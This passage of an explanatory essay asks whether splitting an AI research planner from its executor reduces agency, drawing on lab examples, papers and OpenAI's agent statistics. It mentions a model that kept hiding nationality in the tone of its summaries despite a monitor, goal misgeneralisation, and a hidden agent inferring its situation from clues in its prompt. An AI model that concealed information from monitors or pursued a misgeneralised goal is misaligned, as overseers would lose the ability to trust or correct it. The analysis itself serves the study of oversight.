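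An accident in their loan experiment shows how persistent earlier habits can be. In one run, they reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake and so rewarded the model for using nationality in its summaries. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention nationality openly, and kept hiding it in its tone. They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned the reward. A habit of not mentioning something is very different from a goal, but the same thing could happen with a planner. If it never writes plans without fallback options, training can't reward it for doing so.

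Researchers could run the missing test with two copies of one model. They would train the first on results in a simulated laboratory where it could use tools, then give both copies the same rubric training as planners. They would then tell each copy that its technician skips steps, and count its requests for equipment. The simulated work would also teach the first copy more about laboratories, which could change its plans without making it more goal-directed. To allow for this, the researchers could include questions for which extra equipment would yield no information, and check whether the first copy still requests it.

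## What changes when results come back to the planner?

A planner's agency may depend not only on its training but also on whether it receives the results of its plans. An open-loop planner never receives them, while a closed-loop planner does and can revise the plan in response.

A plan can respond to results that the planner never sees. Suppose the battery researchers want to use the majority result from three runs of experiment A, the chemical analysis. Running A on two cells, and on a third only if the first two disagree, always gives the same answer as running it on all three. The first two runs agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so this plan destroys 2.18 cells on average instead of three. The technician can read the results and apply the rule without consulting the planner again.

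This works because the planner could list every possible result. But if the technician opens a cell and finds a corroded metal foil, which neither hypothesis predicts, the plan has no instruction for it. Then either the technician works out what to do or somebody asks the planner.

### Why research is hard to plan in advance

A plan that covers every case grows very quickly. Ten experiments with two possible results each need 1,023 instructions, as calculated earlier. With three possible results each, the number of decisions is:

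1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = (3¹⁰ − 1) / 2 = 29,524

If the researchers ask the planner again after each result, it makes only ten decisions. The other 29,514 concern situations that never arise.

Soares made this argument in a comment under Raemon's dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, using the example of biological experiments. He added that the plan's length is not the only problem, because the right response to a surprising result is often to digest it and rethink the whole subject. To write the full plan in advance, a planner would have to do that rethinking for every possible surprise, including inventing theories to explain results nobody will ever get. He described reasoners as "a way of compressing plans".

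The figure of 29,524 overstates the difficulty if most results are predictable, because a planner can skip the unlikely branches. Suppose each experiment has one expected result, with a probability of 80%, and two surprising ones, at 10% each. The table shows how large a plan must be to allow for a given number of surprises, and the chance that it still applies when the researchers reach the tenth experiment.

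| Surprises the plan allows for | Decisions written down | Chance the plan still applies at the tenth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13% |
| One | 100 | 44% |
| Two | 580 | 74% |
| Any number | 29,524 | 100% |

A plan with 580 decisions is long, but software could follow it. Open-loop planning is therefore feasible for routine work, where surprises are few and of known kinds. It fails much sooner for the research that people most want help with, because they can't list the possible results in advance.

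Commenters under the dialogue tested the argument on chess. One thought that a written set of instructions might beat a particular player at least once. Another looked for an opening in which Magnus Carlsen, a world-class player, would reply predictably. Multiplying the frequencies of Black's replies in past games gave about a 20% chance that the game would still be following the script after six moves. The person who had defended the idea gave it up. Soares agreed that people can shorten chess plans to some extent without including a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified.

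He also listed what a planner could return when asked to solve a large, messy problem. It could return no plan, or run out of memory and time. It could return a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold. Or it could require observations as they come in and return one step at a time, with steps that people may not be able to understand. He thought calling this last kind an oracle only makes people feel safer than they should. He allowed that some hard problems might not need any of this, and that a lot of fast trial and error might cure cancer.

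Ngo's earlier point was that people have to think while they carry out plans. In the discussion under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the essay with the paperclip thought experiment, the writer answered that thinking of a good next step, given what has happened so far, is still different from being an agent that takes it. Both can be right, because a planner that can't do all its thinking in advance could still do all the thinking as results come in and leave the acting to something else.

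The loop also changes how far ahead the planner must look. An open-loop planner has to look ten experiments ahead, which takes the long horizon and broad world model that critics associate with agents. A closed-loop planner needs only a much shorter horizon, because the laboratory supplies each result before the next decision. Each of its answers is also shorter and easier to check. A laboratory can therefore reduce how far ahead its planner looks by consulting it more often, but the planner then influences every stage of the research.

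### Does a planner that keeps revising want something?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares argued that the more an AI's performance depends on making long-term plans and revising them around obstacles, the more consistently it will steer whatever it interacts with into particular states. He used "wanting" only in a behaviourist sense, to describe behaviour that is visible from outside. For example, a person who wants a good meal finds another way to get one when the usual prey dies out. Soares thinks that keeping a target despite obstacles is a large part of being able to reach it.

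He added that the target might not be the one the developers trained for, as in the goal misgeneralisation described earlier. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control.

In the battery laboratory, the planner might recommend building the sensor. When the researchers report that the supplier is three months late, it recommends borrowing a sensor from another department. When that department refuses, it recommends a cruder design that uses parts already in stock. This persistence could come entirely from the researchers, even if the planner appears to want a sensor. They asked the same question three times with different facts, and a sensor may have been the best answer each time.

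Changing the question would help separate these explanations. The sensor is no use for detecting a fault in the separator, the thin sheet between the electrodes, so the researchers could ask the planner which experiment would best detect one. A planner that was only answering the question would drop the sensor, while one that has picked up a lasting preference for equipment may find a reason to keep it.

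MONA, the training method discussed earlier, also suggests that a system can get long-range results without long-range goals of its own, because the foresight comes from its overseer.

A later review of Soares's post, on the same page, gives some reasons why his argument isn't conclusive. An AI could pursue a long-term goal and also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to choose integrity when the two conflict. Its goal could be built so that it doesn't lead to betrayal in new situations. Or people could decline to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, for example by keeping humans in the loop. Separating planning from execution is a version of this last option, and it depends on the humans doing more than passing messages.

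### Planners without a memory

Bengio and colleagues say that feeding their Scientist AI's outputs and new observations into its next query would turn it into an agent. To prevent this, they propose that it keep no memory between questions.

Identical questions get the same answer, so reviewers can rerun a question to check that nothing outside it influenced the answer.

The remedy is less simple than it sounds, because Bengio and colleagues' own research cycle also returns observations to the system. Presumably they intend the system to learn about batteries and not about its own past advice. But a laboratory record such as "we ran A, then built a sensor" largely reveals what the planner recommended. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation from clues in the question. They suggest leaving out any reference to the AI, or using the imaginary world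 they propose for forecasts, in which the AI has no influence.

#### What forgetting costs

A planner without a memory loses very little on a single question, but in a research programme that lasts months, somebody has to restate everything that matters before each recommendation. Suppose each experiment produces a 2,000-word report. A planner with a memory reads nine reports, or 18,000 words, before making its tenth recommendation. A planner that starts afresh each time reads none before the first recommendation, one before the second, and so on up to nine, for a total of 45 reports, or 90,000 words. Over a hundred experiments, it reads 50 times as much as the planner with a memory. Current models read quickly, so the extra reading mainly adds expense.

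Omissions are a worse problem. Suppose the researchers order parts for a sensor in January, and the parts still haven't arrived in February. If nobody tells the planner about the order, it may recommend ordering them again. It may also keep proposing an idea that failed in the first week, because people tend to record what worked. And it loses any half-formed suspicion that was not worth writing down at the time, though such suspicions sometimes lead human scientists to their next idea.

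A summary would shorten the reading, but its effect depends on who writes it. If the researchers write it, they decide what the planner knows, which gives them a real share in its decisions. If the planner writes it for its next instance, the summary is a memory that returns the planner's own outputs to it, in the way Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Much of a research programme can still continue if the planner has no memory. Once the sensor is in stock, a planner that reads the stock list will find that the sensor test offers 0.92 bits, more than any other experiment, and will recommend it. The planner needs no record that an earlier instance asked for the sensor, or why. It needs only the current probabilities and equipment, which the laboratory stores, and the question, which the researchers supply every week.

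So the remedy reduces the planner's agency more than that of the laboratory as a whole. The planner has no lasting goal of its own, but together with the notebook and the weekly question it pursues one for months. As long as people are the ones asking the question, they can easily end that pursuit by asking a different one or none at all, which is an advantage over a planner with its own agenda.

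### The software around the planner

A short program can ask the questions instead. It could do the following:

1. Give the planner the question and all results so far.
2. Send the experiment it recommends to a robot.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Stop if one hypothesis has reached the required probability, and otherwise return to step 1.

None of these steps needs much intelligence. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* says that the agent "doesn't have to be the smart piece of the system".

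*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement in general terms by comparing language-model agents with brains. In animals, prediction developed to improve control of the body, and the parts of the brain that predict are closely tied to the parts that move muscles and process the senses. Developers of language-model agents instead train a model to predict text first, then add software that turns its text into actions. The paper calls the boundary between the model and this software the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind from body, though it makes no claim about minds.

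The software surrounding the model stores memory, defines the available tools, grants permissions, and controls when to retry or stop. The paper calls these functions "exogenous" control when they sit outside the model and "endogenous" control when the model has learned to perform them itself.

The last step of the four-step program supplies the persistence that supporters of the split say a planner lacks. If the planner always recommends experiment A and the program stops when either hypothesis reaches a 95% probability, the program uses 2.4 cells on average. Raising only that threshold, to 99.9%, increases the average to 5.0 cells. This makes the laboratory about twice as persistent without changing the planner.

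This supports a narrow version of the supporters' claim, since the planner does lack the part that persists. It also shows that this part can be as small as four lines of code, so Yudkowsky's remark about one line is only a slight exaggeration here.

#### Where control is moving

The paper distinguishes three ways of building such systems. "Bounded services" give advice and leave the power to act to people. The paper includes the Scientist AI in this group. Cartesian agents, the most common kind today, combine a model with engineered software. "Integrated agents" learn most of the control themselves. A planner separated from its executor is a bounded service if people run the loop, but it becomes part of a Cartesian agent if the four-step program runs the loop instead.

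According to the paper, control is likely to move into the model unless developers deliberately resist it. As developers train models on the results of many-step tasks with tools, the models learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. The system diagram can still show the planner and the program as separate while the program makes fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the battery laboratory, this would mean deleting the 95% rule and letting the planner say when it has learned enough. Persistence would then come from the planner instead of the program, even though the planner still only writes text.

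Keeping control outside the model also has drawbacks. The software and the model have to exchange all information through text or a similar format, and changing the wording of a prompt or the layout of the memory can noticeably change the model's behaviour. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is because the surrounding software is poor, and a small repair can make it much more capable at once. This complicates measuring a planner's agency, since a low score in one set-up may partly reflect bad software, and another laboratory could connect the same planner to something better.

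Bounded services have a different weakness. Besides being influenced by the advice, people may come to rely on it and stop checking anything. The human in the loop would then do roughly what the four-step program does.

### Working systems compared

Google's Co-Scientist returns its components' criticism of a proposal to the planner, but it does not run laboratory experiments to test the proposal. This feedback can make a plan sound better without showing whether it works, and the ideation–execution study suggests that the difference between how good a plan sounds and how well it works is large. Scientists can add observations by reporting what happened, but they decide whether and when to do so.

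Robin, the FutureHouse system, relies on people to run experiments and uses the results to plan the next ones. In its best-known project, on the eye disease dry age-related macular degeneration, it proposed a treatment strategy and candidate drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data. It then proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the effect worked, and identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already in use, as a promising candidate. People decided whether to run each experiment, but Robin came up with most of the options they considered.

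Two OpenAI projects used similar planners with different executors. With Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard method for copying DNA. Scientists carried out the changes and returned the results, and the method became far more efficient. With Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, received the measurements and designed the next batch. This lowered the cost of making the protein.

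The Ginkgo system is more agentic when measured by directness, because machines carried out most of the experiments. Both projects used much the same loop, in which the planner chose an experiment, received the result and used it to choose the next. The robots mainly allowed far more experiments per round, which gives the planner more information and people less time to consider each choice.

| System | Who plans | Who carries out the plan | What returns to the planner |
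|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | AI, with comments from scientists | People | Criticism from its own components and from scientists |
| Robin | AI | People | Laboratory data, which it analyses itself |
| GPT-5 with Red Queen Bio | AI | People | Results of the changed method |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | AI | Mostly an automated laboratory | Measurements from each batch |
| Enzyme design system (*EnzymeRSI*) | AI | Software and laboratory devices | Measurements, kept apart from instrument faults |

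In all five cases, an AI does most of the planning and gets some kind of result back. None involves a planner that only writes a plan, such as "run A, then B", and then stops.

#### Sharing both jobs

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2026) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an AI agent share both the planning and the execution of a research task, usually one that involves searching and summarising scientific papers. The agent proposes a plan, and the researcher can edit, add or delete steps and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can also run one step at a time, correct its output, and change the rest of the plan in response. The design is a reaction to tools that finish planning before execution begins, which Feng and colleagues consider too rigid because plans often need to change once the first results are in.

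In a laboratory study, 16 researchers each worked on unfinished questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with an ordinary chat window that used a similar agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer towards something helpful, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. But their ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the output didn't differ significantly, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 for both.

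With the chat window, they spent 54% of the session reading the agent's output and 3% trying to correct it. With Cocoa, they spent 34% reading and 15% correcting outputs or doing steps themselves. Several preferred to run one step at a time so that an early mistake wouldn't spread to later steps.

It is harder to judge how much of the plan participants took over. Of the 86 steps completed, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. They also added 12 steps and deleted 4. They left about two-thirds of the steps as written, and most participants gave the agent every step, including those Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some said they were curious to see how the agent would do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do steps personally.

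Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves than they had before, including strategic decisions, running experiments, close reading and working out what was new about an idea. One kept the final step because it concerned the main innovation, which nobody had done before, and said "I don't trust the agent" with it. Another said they would have given the agent more steps if they had still been exploring the topic.

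The sample was small and made up of people who had volunteered to keep using the tool, and the agent never operated laboratory equipment. Still, it is some evidence about how people divide the work when they're free to choose. They kept the steps where judgement mattered most, which were in both planning and execution.

A closed loop also complicates the earlier estimate of the executor's share of the choice. A person who leaves a plan alone at the start may still change it after the second result, so their share depends on how often they can step in and whether they do. For example, a technician who approves each of ten successive steps has ten chances to veto, while one who approves the whole plan at the start has only one.

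### The pressure to join planning and execution

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gave an early argument that separate planners won't last. Branwen argues that a tool that waits for a person to read its advice is slower and more expensive than an agent that acts, so people in competitive fields will replace tools with agents. He also argues that an agent becomes better at the task than a tool that has to learn from whatever it is given, because the agent can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try.

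Suppose a robot can test a battery electrolyte in two hours, and each test depends on the previous result. Ten tests take 20 hours if no one has to approve them, but ten days if a researcher approves the next test every morning. The researcher could instead approve a full day of 12 tests in advance. But with three possible results per test, a plan covering every outcome would contain 265,720 decisions, which is more than anyone will read. In practice, the researcher can approve the loop of planning and testing instead of each plan.

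The economic argument is weaker where experiments are slow. If a charging test takes three months, a day of human review adds about 1% to the total time. This economic pressure is therefore strongest in computing and highly automated laboratories, and weakest in fields such as clinical medicine, where the speed of research depends on patients.

The learning argument applies only partly to planners. A closed-loop planner chooses its own data through whoever carries out its plans, so it gets much of the benefit that Branwen attributes only to agents. This counts against his prediction, because a laboratory can get that benefit without connecting the planner to the robot. It counts at least as much against the claim that such a planner isn't an agent.

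The review of Soares's post describes a commercial incentive to make language models pursue long-term goals. They don't seem to be trying hard to do this on their own, which relieves one person but disappoints another, who wants to fix it because a model that did so could run a company. Any progress on that fix is bad news for the person who was relieved.

#### How much people still steer

OpenAI's figures on its own research give some idea of how far planning and execution have been joined. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often AI agents finish research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25%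 of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

People mostly do the planning and the AI carries it out, which is the reverse of the split that supporters propose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report from September, describes an analysis that sorted the agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Use of the agents had grown across the phases since January, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning, and people continued to set priorities and assess results.

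People still do the planning partly because the agents aren't yet good enough at it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with planning experiments and with research judgement, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If that is the main reason, people may hand over the planning once they are no longer better at it. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI chose this division to make its systems less agentic.

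In the reverse split, a system executes research but somebody else decides what the research is for. A system that receives a well-defined task, works on it for the equivalent of several hours, fixes its own errors and reports back is still an agent by almost any of the definitions discussed earlier. Taking away high-level planning evidently leaves it with plenty of agency, because it still does all the smaller planning that execution requires. Taking execution away from a closed-loop planner similarly leaves it with plenty of agency.

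Planning and execution are also not fully separate in practice. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in the same group described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people.

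Codex was meant to carry out plans, but it began contributing to them because it was the one working with the results. This example, from a company's account of its own work, illustrates Ngo's point about thinking during execution. It also suggests that a laboratory could drift from a reverse split to no split without anyone deciding to.

The amount of work agents do makes close steering difficult. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and two-thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. A researcher working this way can set the direction and look at the results, but can't follow most of the decisions in between. One interviewed researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas for much longer. Others said that the agents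 still lacked taste in research and produced low-quality work that needs close review before anyone commits serious computing time to it.
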